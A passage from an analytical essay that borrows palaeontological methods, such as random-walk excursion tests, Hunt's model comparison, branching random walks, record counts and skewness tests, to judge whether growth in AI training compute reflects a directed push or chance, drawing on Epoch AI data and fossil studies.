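| 0.4 (a factor of 2.5) | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 (a factor of 4) | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 (a factor of 6.3) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

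With 12 steps, R falls below the cut-off once s exceeds 0.52, a typical factor of 3.3. Dividing the same six years into more steps does not by itself raise R. Using quarters doubles n, but a quarter allows less time for change, so s should shrink by a factor of √2, which leaves R at 2.9. The columns of the table differ because each assumes a different interval between developers' fresh decisions (a year, half a year or a quarter) but the same typical size of decision.

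The four orders of magnitude are also partly an assumption, because they come from extending a fitted slope. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, is about 1,600 times the size of GPT-3, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. If no developer had exceeded it by late 2026, R would be 2.3, barely above the cut-off. Both figures also describe the largest runs, and the maximum to date can never decrease, which makes a finding of direction more likely.

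One could estimate s from the data instead of assuming it, but the result depends heavily on how s is defined. If s is the scatter of the steps around their own average, perfectly steady growth gives an s of zero and an infinite R. But s could instead be the typical size of a step, measured from zero. Steady growth then counts as variation, and R can never exceed √n, however fast the series grows. A series of five steps could therefore never pass the test, because √5 is 2.236 and the cut-off is 2.241.

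Epoch's "confident" estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3 at 90% confidence, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.29 orders of magnitude. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.41, so measurement error alone could produce an apparent s of 0.4 in a series whose true steps were all identical. Unlike real shocks, these errors do not accumulate, so an analyst who mistakes them for shocks will overestimate how far the walk wanders and may miss a real direction.

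### Why one developer's models are too few

A sign test counts only rises and falls, so it doesn't require an estimate of s. If rises and falls are equally likely, the chance of five rises in a row is 1 in 32. Five falls in a row would be equally unlikely, so the two-sided probability is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 5% level. Six rises in a row give 0.031, which is below it. A developer therefore needs at least seven successive models, each larger than the last, before the test can reject an unbiased walk.

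A series that includes a fall needs more models to pass. The two-sided probability is 0.070 with one fall among eight changes and 0.039 with one among nine. OpenAI's flagship line would therefore need at least ten models, because GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A one-sided test would halve these probabilities, and five rises without a fall would be enough. A one-sided test would be appropriate if someone had predicted growth in advance, but the question arose because people had already seen compute grow.

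The sign test could miss even a strong tendency toward larger models. If a developer makes each new model larger with a probability of 90%, the chance of six rises in six attempts is only 53%. At 80% it is 26%. The test also ignores the size of each step, so the roughly 67-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 counts the same as a 10% increase. A failure to reject the random walk in one developer's record is almost uninformative, because the test could hardly have rejected it.

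### Comparing direction, random walk and stasis

Tests of this kind make the random walk the default, rejecting it only if the data against it are strong enough. Gene Hunt, in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (2006), proposed comparing several models on equal terms. He described evolution as a walk with two parameters, the mean and the variance of its steps. The model is directional if both are free, and becomes an unbiased random walk with one parameter if the mean is fixed at zero. The stasis model also has two parameters, a central value and the variance of the fluctuations around it.

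For each model, Hunt finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. This maximum probability is the likelihood, L. A model with more parameters can nearly always fit better, so he uses the Akaike information criterion, which charges for each of the K parameters:

AIC = −2 log L + 2K

Lower scores are better. For small samples, Hunt recommends a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2K(K+1)/(N−K−1), where N is the number of observations. The differences between scores give Akaike weights, which add up to one and measure the relative support for each model.

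The small-sample correction matters a great deal for training runs. Suppose the steps in a series average a rise of one third of an order of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose also that the figures contain no error and that the only candidates are the directional model and the unbiased walk. With 12 steps, the directional model receives 85% of the weight and the unbiased walk 15%. With five steps of the same average and scatter, the directional model receives 12% and the unbiased walk 88%, because the penalty for the directional model's second parameter outweighs the improvement in fit.

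Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, applied the method to more than 250 series of fossil measurements and found that directional change had the most support in only 5% of them. His course slides, *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, report that random walks had the most support in 49% and stasis in 46% of 251 series from 53 lineages. Each series had between 6 and 114 samples, and the organisms ranged from foraminifera to mammals. Later, larger surveys have found directional change somewhat more often, in about one series in ten.

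These percentages show how rarely a sustained direction stands out, even in series that scientists thought worth measuring. They are not a forecast for AI models, whose history is very different from that of fossil molluscs. Short series may explain some of the rarity, because AICc favours the simpler model for them. The method can also go wrong in long series. In the simulations in *Identification of the Mode of Evolution in Incomplete Carbonate Successions*, the tests failed to identify random walks even when the fossil record was complete, and support for the correct answer declined as the series grew longer.

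The best-supported model also depends on which models are compared. The slides include the trilobite *Flexicalymene*, whose number of body rings changed over about two million years. One group of researchers described the change as a pulse, while a later author cited the same fossils as an example of gradual change. Hunt's comparison gives 51% of the weight to one jump between two periods of stasis, 38% to an unbiased walk and 12% to directional change. If the jump model had been left out, the unbiased walk would have had about three quarters of the weight. A series of training runs with one very large increase, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, could produce a similar result.

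About 5,000 fossil sticklebacks, from lake sediments with countable yearly layers, record a population's loss of its bony armour. Independent evidence indicated that natural selection favoured the loss, yet numerous tests for direction failed to detect a trend. Hunt and his colleagues then fitted a model in which selection moves a trait towards an optimum, quickly at first and more slowly as the trait gets close. This model outperformed the random walk, with a weight of over 99%. The earlier tests had looked for a constant trend, but the trend weakened as the fish approached the optimum. A test for steady growth could similarly miss the trend in a developer's training runs if the developer raises compute quickly to a planned level and then stays there.

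### A random walk with a directional term or a line with noise

Even after rejecting an unbiased walk, one has to decide what kind of directional series to put in its place. The regressions behind the published growth rates assume a fixed line with noise around it:

X(t) = a + bt + u(t)

The noise u(t) affects only one date. If one run is three times larger than the line predicts, the forecast for the next run is still on the line. In a random walk with a directional term, the next run starts from the larger size, and the excess carries over to every later run.

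The two models can have the same average growth rate but give very different forecasts. Suppose Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest run in September 2026, when fivefold annual growth would have brought the record to 3 × 10²⁷. The fixed line assumes the shortfall is temporary and predicts 1.5 × 10²⁸ for September 2027. The random walk multiplies the actual record by five and predicts 2.5 × 10²⁷, one-sixth as much.

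They also give different uncertainties for the growth rate. Epoch's interval of fourfold to sixfold a year comes from resampling models as if each deviation from the line were independent. If the deviations accumulate, the uncertainty is larger. For a walk with 12 half-yearly steps and an s of 0.4, a 90% interval around fivefold growth runs from about twofold to twelvefold a year. This value of s is again an assumption, and having several models at each date would narrow the range. Even so, a regression can make a growth rate look much more certain than it is.

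Econometricians try to separate the two models with unit-root tests. Let x be the distance of the series from its trend line, and suppose that a fraction φ of this distance carries over to the next step:

x(t) = φx(t−1) + e

If φ is 0, the series is a line with independent noise. If φ is 1, each shock lasts forever and the series is a random walk, which econometricians describe as having a unit root. A common test checks whether the series tends to move back towards the line after a shock, as it should if φ is below 1. The test needs many observations. With a φ of 0.8, a third of a shock remains after five steps, so a series of 12 steps shows very few complete returns. A random walk has a unit root whether or not m is zero, so the test does not show whether the series has a direction. Failing to reject a unit root in training compute would therefore not suggest that its growth was accidental.

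A break, which is a lasting change in the level or slope of the line, can also mislead the test. Training compute began growing faster around 2010. If an analyst fits one line to the whole history since 1950, compute will stray from it for years at a time, even if it followed one line exactly before 2010 and a steeper one exactly afterwards. These persistent deviations can make the series look like a random walk.

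Measurement error can also make a random walk look like a straight trend. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, tested Hunt's model on simulated and real fossils. The average step was often easy to estimate, unless it was small compared with the variance of the steps. With realistic measurement errors, the variance was extremely hard to estimate. Estimates were often negative, which is impossible for a variance, so the analyst has to set it to zero, and the model reduces to a straight line plus measurement error. Public estimates of recent training runs have errors large enough to cause the same problem, so a good fit to a straight line would not show that deviations from the trend disappear over time.

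The simple model also assumes that observations are equally spaced in time, but training runs arrive at irregular intervals. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* addresses the same problem in fossils by using a continuous-time walk, in which the expected change and the variance both grow with the time between observations. Applied to training compute, this walk would allow for less change over the five months from Grok-3 to Grok 4 than over the two years from GPT-4 to Grok-3.

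### Hindcasts of technology costs

No single technology has a long enough record to settle which model is better, but the combined records of many technologies may be enough. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, pooled such records and tested how well a random walk with a directional term would have predicted them. They studied a general form of Moore's law, the tendency of many technologies to get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year.

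Farmer and Lafond began with data on 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals, household appliances and beer. Most of the data came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and many of the series had only 15 or 20 yearly values. They then dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly, so their results describe how predictable progress is among technologies that improved and don't measure how often technologies improve.

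The test they used for this selection compares total change with accumulated chance, much as Bookstein's does, but uses the last point of the series instead of the most extreme one. Their published figures imply a ratio of about 12.7 for the falling cost of transistors, 3.8 for solar panels and 0.7 for crude oil, which has no clear trend. Nuclear electricity has a ratio of about 2.6, but its cost rose. The training-compute example's ratio of 2.9 would fall between those of nuclear electricity and solar panels.

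For the 53 remaining technologies, Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts, which are forecasts of the past using only the data available before each date. At each date they averaged the five most recent yearly changes and projected that average forward from the latest cost. They did this for every possible date and every horizon up to 20 years, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The random walk predicted costs more accurately on average than a line fitted by regression, especially over short horizons.

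Their main result concerns how the errors grow. If w is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend and h the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

h + h²/w

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, and it grows with the square of the horizon because the error grows in proportion to the horizon. When the trend is estimated from five past changes, the two terms are equal at five years. At 20 years, the error in the trend contributes four times as much as the new shocks. The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts.

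They were too large, however, by about a factor of two in squared error. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation: an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. They added it by letting part of each year's shock carry over to the next:

step = m + v(t) + θv(t−1)

Here v(t) is this year's new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors across all 20 years, while the model without autocorrelation fell well outside the margin of error. The exact value is less certain. Averaging estimates from the individual series gave only 0.25, and Farmer and Lafond doubted that all technologies share one value. Some of the autocorrelation may also be an artefact, because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes its successive changes look related.

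If the sizes of training runs were as autocorrelated as technology costs, with a θ of 0.63, the long-run spread of the walk would be 1.38 times as large. R would then fall from 2.9 to 2.1, below the cut-off. Autocorrelation is plausible, because a company that has just opened a very large data centre can use it for several runs. It is unknown whether it is anywhere near as strong as in technology costs.

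The study offers a rough check on the assumed s of 0.4. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year, and they fitted two curves to this relation. Extended to a quantity that grows fivefold a year, the curves give an s of 0.22 or 0.38 per half-year, so the assumption is not absurd. But training compute grows nearly twice as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell, which was the fastest improvement in their data, and nobody knows whether the relation holds for quantities other than costs.

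The hindcasts are good evidence that a trend can be worth extrapolating even if it follows a random walk. Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, which would not happen if old trends were irrelevant to new ones. Some technologies' trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. At the longest horizons, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, but the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years, and fewer technologies had data beyond that.

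The uncertainty is still large. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar panels. Panels had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, yet the forecast gave about a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. For training compute, the formula with 12 half-yearly steps and an s of 0.4 gives a typical error of about 1.5 orders of magnitude after four years. Fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 625 over that time, but the forecast could easily be thirty times too high or too low.

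### What a rejected random walk reveals about causes

Rejecting an unbiased walk shows that chance steps of the assumed size would rarely produce so much change. The average step may not have been zero, but the steps may also have been larger or more closely related than assumed, or the selection of the data may have favoured growth. A test on training compute would therefore be convincing only if its result held under reasonable changes to s, n and the choice of models.

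If it did survive them, the cause would still be unknown. Developers might aim for larger runs because they expect better models, or because they fear falling behind a competitor. A developer with a constant budget and no wish to grow would also train larger models over time as chips became cheaper. Each of these would make m positive, and the series alone cannot show which one did. The test also doesn't show how much of the growth came from this push rather than from chance. Mix notes that an excursion test can distinguish pure chance from chance combined with selection, but cannot measure how much each contributed.

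Mix also draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection of organisms that have a trait and selection for the trait itself. A trait can spread because it accompanies another that natural selection favours. Training compute may be such a trait. If developers keep whichever model performs best, and larger runs usually perform better, compute will rise even if nobody values it for its own sake. The series would look the same if developers pursued size as a goal. A difference could appear if someone found a way to train an equally good model with less compute, because developers who wanted only performance could then choose smaller runs.

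## How records rise when no developer aims higher

The largest training run to date is a running record, so it will probably rise even if developers choose sizes with no common direction. Most published growth rates describe records or something close to them, such as the top five or ten models. The share of the growth that could come from this effect alone depends on the number of models, how much their sizes vary, and whether developers base new models' sizes on those of old ones.

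### Independent draws from one distribution

Suppose that every developer picks the size of a run at random from one fixed distribution and ignores all earlier runs. The tenth run is then equally likely to take any rank among the first ten, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of setting a record. As *Extremes and Records* (2019) explains, the nth run sets a record with a chance of 1/n, and the expected number of records is

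1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

This comes to 2.9 records in 10 runs, 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000.

If the logarithm of training run size follows a normal distribution, the largest of 10 runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of 100 is 2.51 above it, and the largest of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, going from 10 runs to 1,000 raises the record by 1.7 orders, or 50-fold, while the typical run stays the same size. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it only another fourfold. Starting from 10 runs, it would take nearly 40 million to raise the record 10,000-fold, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the rise since 2020.

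Tracking the ten largest training runs instead of only the largest does not remove the effect. The nth draw has a 10/n chance of being among the ten largest so far, so about 56 of 1,000 independent draws would count as frontier models under Epoch's top-ten definition. A line fitted through those 56 would usually slope upwards.

The number of records is a better check on this explanation than their size. Sevilla and colleagues found 26 record-setting models among the roughly 120 they studied from 1952 to 2022, not counting two Go programs. Independent draws would have produced about 5.4 records, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the sizes clearly did not come from one fixed distribution. But frequent records do not require a push towards larger runs. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews Majumdar and Ziff's result that an unbiased random walk of n steps sets about √(4n/π)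 records on average. For 120 steps that is about 12, and roughly one walk in ten would set 26 or more. Treating models from many developers as a single walk is crude, but the comparison shows how much inheritance raises the number of records.

Record counts are better evidence of an underlying trend when observations are nearly independent, as with temperatures on the same calendar day in different years. Wergen describes a study of 202 European weather stations that found about 40% more heat records between 1975 and 2005 than a stable climate would produce. The method works less well for AI models because each model's size depends on the sizes of earlier ones.

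Sports statisticians have also asked whether growth in the number of athletes can alone explain frequent records. *Records in a changing world* describes Yang's model of Olympic records, in which the number of athletes multiplies by a factor a between Games and their ability doesn't change. The chance that a given Games produces a record then settles at 1 − 1/a. Yang estimated a at 1.08, which gives a chance of about 7%, and concluded that this was too low to explain how often athletes were setting records. Later researchers tried a model in which the athletes improve.

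Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the number of notable models with known training compute has grown 18% a year since 2010. If their sizes all came from one distribution, then by the same formula the record would be broken in about 15% of years, or once every six or seven. Epoch estimates that it was broken in both 2023 and 2025.

### Unbiased steps in a growing family

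A growing number of models raises the record size much more when each model's size depends on its parent's. One model can have several successors, because its developer may build two new models from it and other companies may copy its design. Suppose every model has two successors, and a separate coin toss makes each one either three times as large as its parent or a third as large. The tenth generation has 1,024 models, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming from a line in which size tripled every time. On average, one of them is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times the size of the original, even though half of all successors are smaller than their parents and the median model is no larger than the first.

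Mathematicians call this process a branching random walk. In a more general version, each model has m successors on average, and each step has an average of zero and a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude. If the steps are normally distributed, the expected number of models in generation n that lie more than vn orders above the start is roughly

mⁿ × exp(−v²n / 2s²)

The first factor grows because there are more models, while the second shrinks because such a large rise becomes less likely. If v is below a certain value, the product grows, and if v is above it, the product falls towards zero. The largest model therefore advances at about that value:

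v = s√(2 ln m) orders of magnitude per generation

Arguin gives the proof for two successors in *Extrema of log-correlated random variables* (2016). *Minima in branching random walks* (2007) calls the general result the Biggins–Hammersley–Kingman theorem, and *The maximum of a branching random walk with stretched exponential tails* (2020) includes a version for steps that are not normally distributed.

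With m = 2 and s = 0.3, a typical step doubles or halves training compute, and the record rises by 0.35 orders of magnitude per generation. At two generations a year, this is 0.71 orders of magnitude, or fivefold growth a year, even though no developer aims for larger runs. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so a straight line is not evidence against chance. The record of a single lineage driven by coin tosses would flatten, but here the number of lineages grows fast enough to offset the falling odds that any one of them reaches the record.

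The record rises more slowly at first. In this example, Arguin's correction subtracts about 0.38 × ln n orders of magnitude after n generations. After 12 generations the rise is 3.3 orders rather than 4.2, or about 3.5-fold a year over six years. The correction leaves out a constant, so this result is approximate. The early rise is slower because related models share ancestors and so are not independent attempts at a record. In the coin example, families average one model with ten heads in a row, but only about a quarter of families include any, because a family with one such model often has several.

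Looking back from the record holder, its ancestry would seem strongly directed. Arguin's analysis implies that every part of the ancestry contributes about equally to the final height, so the line would show fairly steady growth, with models nearly doubling in size each generation. Bookstein's excursion test would give

R = 3.3 / (0.3 × √12) = 3.2

This is well above the cut-off of 2.24, even though every step in the family was unbiased. The test assumes that the analyst chose the lineage without knowing how it would end, but here the analyst picked the most successful of 4,096 lineages.

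Steady growth of this kind requires a growing population. If each model has one successor on average, the formula gives a speed of zero, and every family eventually dies out if the number of successors varies. Lalley and Shao (2012) study this case in *On the Maximal Displacement of a Critical Branching Random Walk* and show that the chance of a family ever reaching height x falls in proportion to 1/x². With s = 0.3 and a variance of one in the number of successors, about 3% of families would ever produce a model 10,000 times the size of the first.

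### Whether there were enough models

In the example, the record grows fivefold a year without any developer aiming higher only if the number of new models doubles every six months, which is fourfold growth a year and about 4,100-fold over six years. The example also requires as many models to be smaller than their predecessors as larger, and the median to stay constant.

Epoch AI's counts have grown far more slowly. The table shows the formula's results for three of them, assuming two generations a year. The last column gives the typical factor, up or down, that each half-yearly step would need for the record to grow fivefold a year.

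| Models counted | Growth in number per year | Growth of the record per year, if s = 0.3 | Typical step needed for fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 11% | 1.6× | 12× |
| All notable base models | 12% | 1.6× | 11× |
| Notable models with known compute | 18% | 1.8× | 7× |
| The example above | 300% | 5.1× | 2× |

The example also predicts many models just below the record. After 12 generations, about 56 models of the latest generation would be within a factor of ten of the largest. Epoch AI's historical median is three such models a year, although the number rose quickly between 2019 and 2024. There were also few companies to train them, with only 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

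Training so many models would also be very expensive. The computing cluster that trained Grok-3 cost an estimated $4 billion. In the example, all the models of the twelfth generation together would need nearly 40 times the compute of the largest one. Epoch projects, from the historical distribution of sizes, that all notable models trained in a year will together use only about five times the compute of the largest. Secret runs could explain some of the difference, but to explain all of it, developers would have to be hiding several times as much training as they reveal.

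The formula does understate the role of chance in one respect, because the industry already had many lineages in 2020. Suppose that there were 100, that their sizes had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and that each then took ten unbiased half-yearly steps with an s of 0.4. The standard deviation would grow to

√(1 + 10 × 0.4²) = 1.61

and the expected size of the largest would rise by 2.51 × 0.61 = 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 34-fold. If the number of lineages also grew 18% a year, the rise would be at most about 100-fold. That is a lot of growth for a process without direction, but far less than the 1,600-fold increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

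Chance could close the gap if s were about 0.56, so that a typical step multiplied or divided compute by 3.7. But the spread of sizes would then double, from one order of magnitude to two. Epoch measured sizes relative to the trend and found no clear change in the shape of their distribution between 2010 and 2024, though the shape varied considerably from year to year. Unbiased variation may therefore have contributed to the record, but it probably did not produce most of the growth. Medians and pairs of successive models are a more direct check, because neither depends on the most extreme lineage.

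### Two Go programs and the fitted trend

Another problem with fitting a line to record-setting models is that outliers are likely to dominate the regression, which is why Sevilla and colleagues advise against it in an appendix to their 2022 paper. In their view, records reflect expensive efforts to advance the state of the art more than the general trend in compute.

Their own data include a clear example. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs from DeepMind, used so much compute for their time that few later models could set a record. With both included, there are seven record-setting models between 2016 and 2022. Excluding them raises the count to nine, because those two records are lost but four later models become records. A very large run early in the period makes growth look slower, because it raises the start of the fitted line and removes the smaller records that would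 have followed. The same run at the end of the period would make growth look faster.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this effect. According to the text, compute for record-setting models doubled about once a year with the Go programs included, and about as fast as in 2010–2015 without them. The accompanying table gives doubling times of 8.5 months with them and 7.5 months without, which equal 2.7-fold and threefold growth per year. The table's 95% interval with the Go programs runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months, so seven records give very little information about the growth rate in any case. Without the two programs, the share of variation explained by release date rises from 66% to 93%. But dropping the points furthest from a line nearly always improves the fit, so the improvement is weak evidence that the remaining models show the true trend.

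### Selection by fame and disclosure

A model has to become known before it can enter a dataset, which favors large models. Sevilla and colleagues selected papers from before 2020 by criteria much like Epoch's, but chose newer ones subjectively because these had had little time to collect citations. They expected a larger dataset to include more obscure papers with smaller budgets. Adding those papers would lower the trend line, but it would change the slope only if selection had become stricter or looser over time.

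A change in which models a dataset includes can look like real growth. Suppose the distribution of model sizes stays the same, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If a dataset includes the largest half of models in early years and only the largest tenth in later years, the average size in the dataset rises ninefold.

Epoch AI's database probably has a temporary bias of this kind in its latest years. The largest models qualify as notable immediately because of their cost, while a small one may take years to gain enough citations or users. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. In a copy of the database from a year earlier, the fall began before 2021, which suggests that much of it disappears as older models qualify. Until they do, the average for recent years is too high. Coverage is also incomplete well below the frontier. In May 2025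 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable.

Leaving small models out of the data affects averages more than records, because a small model could not have set a record. Secrecy about large models does affect records. Sevilla and colleagues named undisclosed models as one possible reason for the apparent slowdown in large-scale runs between 2016 and 2022. Only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023 have a compute estimate. If the largest runs are missing, the published record is too low and recent growth looks slower than it was.

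Epoch AI's search for large models may also miss failures. To compile its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch reviewed the releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware, then looked for other models that scored well on tests and leaderboards or were downloaded often. If a lesser-known developer did a very large run and got a mediocre model, all of these searches could miss it. Epoch also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

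Developers may be more willing to publicise a run that is larger than their last. Epoch's estimates for xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3 draw partly on statements by the company and its owner, Elon Musk, and Grok-3 set the record when it came out. If each new run were equally likely to be larger or smaller than the one before, but developers disclosed every larger run and only half of the smaller ones, two-thirds of the disclosed changes would be increases.

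## Comparing whole populations of models and successive versions

A running record depends only on the largest runs, and a random-walk test follows one series at a time. Palaeontologists also have tests that use a group's smallest members, the shape of its size distribution, and the differences between ancestors and descendants. McShea and others developed these tests to distinguish driven trends, in which most lineages share a bias, from passive ones. No single test is conclusive, so biologists often apply several to the same group.

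### Whether the smallest models have grown

The minimum test compares the smallest members of a group at different dates. In a passive trend, they stay about the same size. In a driven trend, a push acts on every lineage, so they should grow too. A rising minimum is therefore strong evidence of a driven trend, and a flat one suggests a passive trend.

A flat minimum can hide a bias towards growth, because the smallest and largest members of a group tend to become more extreme as the group gains members. In the earlier example, every model has two successors and a typical step doubles or halves training compute. The smallest model shrinks as fast as the largest grows, by about 0.35 orders of magnitude per generation. If a bias also makes each successor 2.25 times larger on average, the median model grows 2.25-fold per generation and the largest about fivefold, but the smallest hardly changes.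 The minimum test then suggests a passive trend, even though every lineage has the same bias towards growth. The test can also suggest a bias where none exists, because the minimum rises if the smallest lineages die out.

For AI as a whole, the minimum training compute has stayed low. In 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released Mamba-3, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It would have needed 35 trillion training tokens to match GPT-3's training compute. Developers of the largest models also make small ones. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, under half of its estimate for the older GPT-4. The test therefore suggests a passive trend for AI models in general.

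That result does not establish the trend within any one series. If a company makes each flagship larger than the last but keeps releasing small models, its flagships follow a driven trend within a passive one. Size trends also differed among groups of cephalopods. *Cephalopod body size and macroecology through deep time* uses the largest known specimens from each interval since the late Cambrian. Ammonoids grew larger over time, as did the group that includes squid and octopuses, but the straight-shelled orthocones mostly shrank after an early increase in size.

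The rules for including models in a database can decide the result of the minimum test. Epoch AI's frontier models are by definition the largest of their time, so the minimum of that set must rise as larger models appear. Its "large-scale" models are those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, so their minimum cannot fall below that threshold. Because both sets leave out small runs, neither can show whether small runs have grown.

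### The body sizes of marine animals

The most extensive use of these ideas is in the study of marine animals. *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals* (Heim, Knope and colleagues, 2015) compiles body sizes for 17,208 genera, or groups of closely related species, from the past 542 million years. Most measurements came from photographs and drawings in a 50-volume reference work on fossil invertebrates. The data cover nearly three quarters of all marine genera in the fossil record, according to Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* (2015).

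Mean animal volume rose 150-fold. That is about a fivefold increase in length, the difference between a sea urchin two inches across and one nearly a foot across. The maximum volume rose more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten. This would look like a passive trend by the minimum test alone.

Heim and his colleagues also simulated neutral drift. They started a computer model with the smaller species of each phylum, a major division of animals such as molluscs or arthropods. At each step a species could produce a new species, remain as it was or go extinct, and a new species could be larger or smaller than its ancestor. Size had no effect on survival in the neutral runs, while larger animals had an advantage in other runs. The neutral runs could not account for the rise in either mean or maximum size.

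Most of the increase in size came from differences between classes, which are large groups within a phylum. Classes whose members were already large early on produced more genera than the others, so they made up a growing share of the total. Heim and colleagues concluded that widespread, lasting selection for size within populations did not explain the trend. Neutral drift had been rejected and the trend had a cause related to size, but comparing ancestors with their descendants might still have found little bias toward growth in most lineages.

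Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell (2020), in *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small*, object that Heim's team could not have included the smallest animals, many of which live between grains of sand and leave few fossils. The neutral simulations predicted that the smallest animals today could have a volume as low as 10⁻⁶ cubic millimetres. The fossils did not show animals that small, but the smallest living gastrotrich, a microscopic worm-like animal, comes close at about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ cubic millimetres. At least five phyla contain animals smaller than the minimum predicted by the simulation that favoured large bodies. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell believe that including these animals would have changed the study's conclusions.

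The objection is strong for the minimum. It does less to explain the maximum, because adding tiny animals to the data does not make the largest ones smaller. But if the missing lineages changed size faster than those in the fossil record, a realistic neutral model would need larger steps, which would also produce a larger maximum. Tiny species are missing from early periods as well as recent ones, so including them would weaken the trend in the mean only if their share of all species had grown.

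The largest AI training runs have shifted from one kind of model to another, like the changes between groups that Heim's team found. The first models above 10²³ FLOP were the Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. Epoch AI found no later game-playing models in its dataset of runs that large. The next run on a similar scale was Google's language model Meena, in 2020, followed by GPT-3 and its imitators. A line through the largest runs therefore does not show the growth of any one kind of model.

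### Skewness and the subclade test

A second kind of test uses the shape of the distribution of sizes. If x is the logarithm of a model's training compute and s the standard deviation of these logarithms, then

skewness = average of (x − mean)³ / s³

A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of zero. A positive value means that the distribution has a long tail of large models.

A lower bound skews a distribution because it cuts off one side. If many lineages start at the bound and a coin toss moves each one up or down a step in every generation, the skewness of their sizes approaches 1.0 after many generations. But a subgroup descended from one model ten steps above the bound needs at least ten generations to reach it, and until then its sizes stay symmetrical. The subclade test uses this difference (a subclade is a branch of a family tree). If the whole group is skewed but branches far from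 the bound are not, the trend is probably passive. If those branches are skewed too, something other than the bound is driving sizes up, such as occasional large increases that no equally large decreases offset.

The test works only when the whole group is skewed, and even then it can miss a strong push. If every lineage tripled in size each year, the distribution would move without changing shape, so its skewness would stay the same. A branch may also have its own lower bound, which would make it look driven.

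The largest AI models cannot serve as the subgroup far from the bound, because a size threshold cuts off the left side of the distribution just as a natural bound would. The 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP have a skewness of about 1.3. Leaving out Grok-3 lowers it to 0.5, because the skewness formula cubes deviations from the mean and so gives extreme values a lot of weight. A proper test would choose subgroups by descent, such as all models developed from one design, and would need far more compute estimates than anyone has published.

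Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, turned the comparison into a measurement. His "analysis of skewness" divides the skewness of a whole group into three parts: skewness between branches, skewness within branches, and skewness that arises because some branches vary more than others. For the numerator of the skewness formula, the division is

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − a)³ + Σ wᵢTᵢ + 3 Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − a)sᵢ²

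Here wᵢ is a branch's share of all models, aᵢ its average, sᵢ its standard deviation, Tᵢ the average cubed deviation within the branch, and a the overall average. By the logic of the subclade test, skewness within branches (the middle term) points to a driven trend, and skewness between branches points to a passive one. Wang identified the last term with a new type of passive trend, in which the branches with above-average values are also the most variable. He applied the method to the sizes of fossil rodents and the muscle geometry of brachiopods.

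Suppose that 80% of AI models are small, with an average of 10²³ FLOP and a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The other 20% average 10²⁵ FLOP with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and both groups are symmetrically distributed. The combined skewness is 1.4. About half comes from the distance between the groups, half from the greater variation among large models, and none from skewness within either group. Under Wang's method, the trend would count as entirely passive. If every developer then made its models ten times larger, these three contributions would stay the same. The method therefore attributes the skewness to different sources without showing what caused the growth.

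### The gap in model sizes

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) examined the parameter counts of 238 notable models. It found that many language models released since 2020 had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but hardly any fell in between.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, they fitted a trend line with random scatter, used it to generate 10,000 artificial datasets with the same dates, and measured the widest gap in each. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000, which is too small for 10,000 simulations to measure directly. For language models alone, the probability was 2%.

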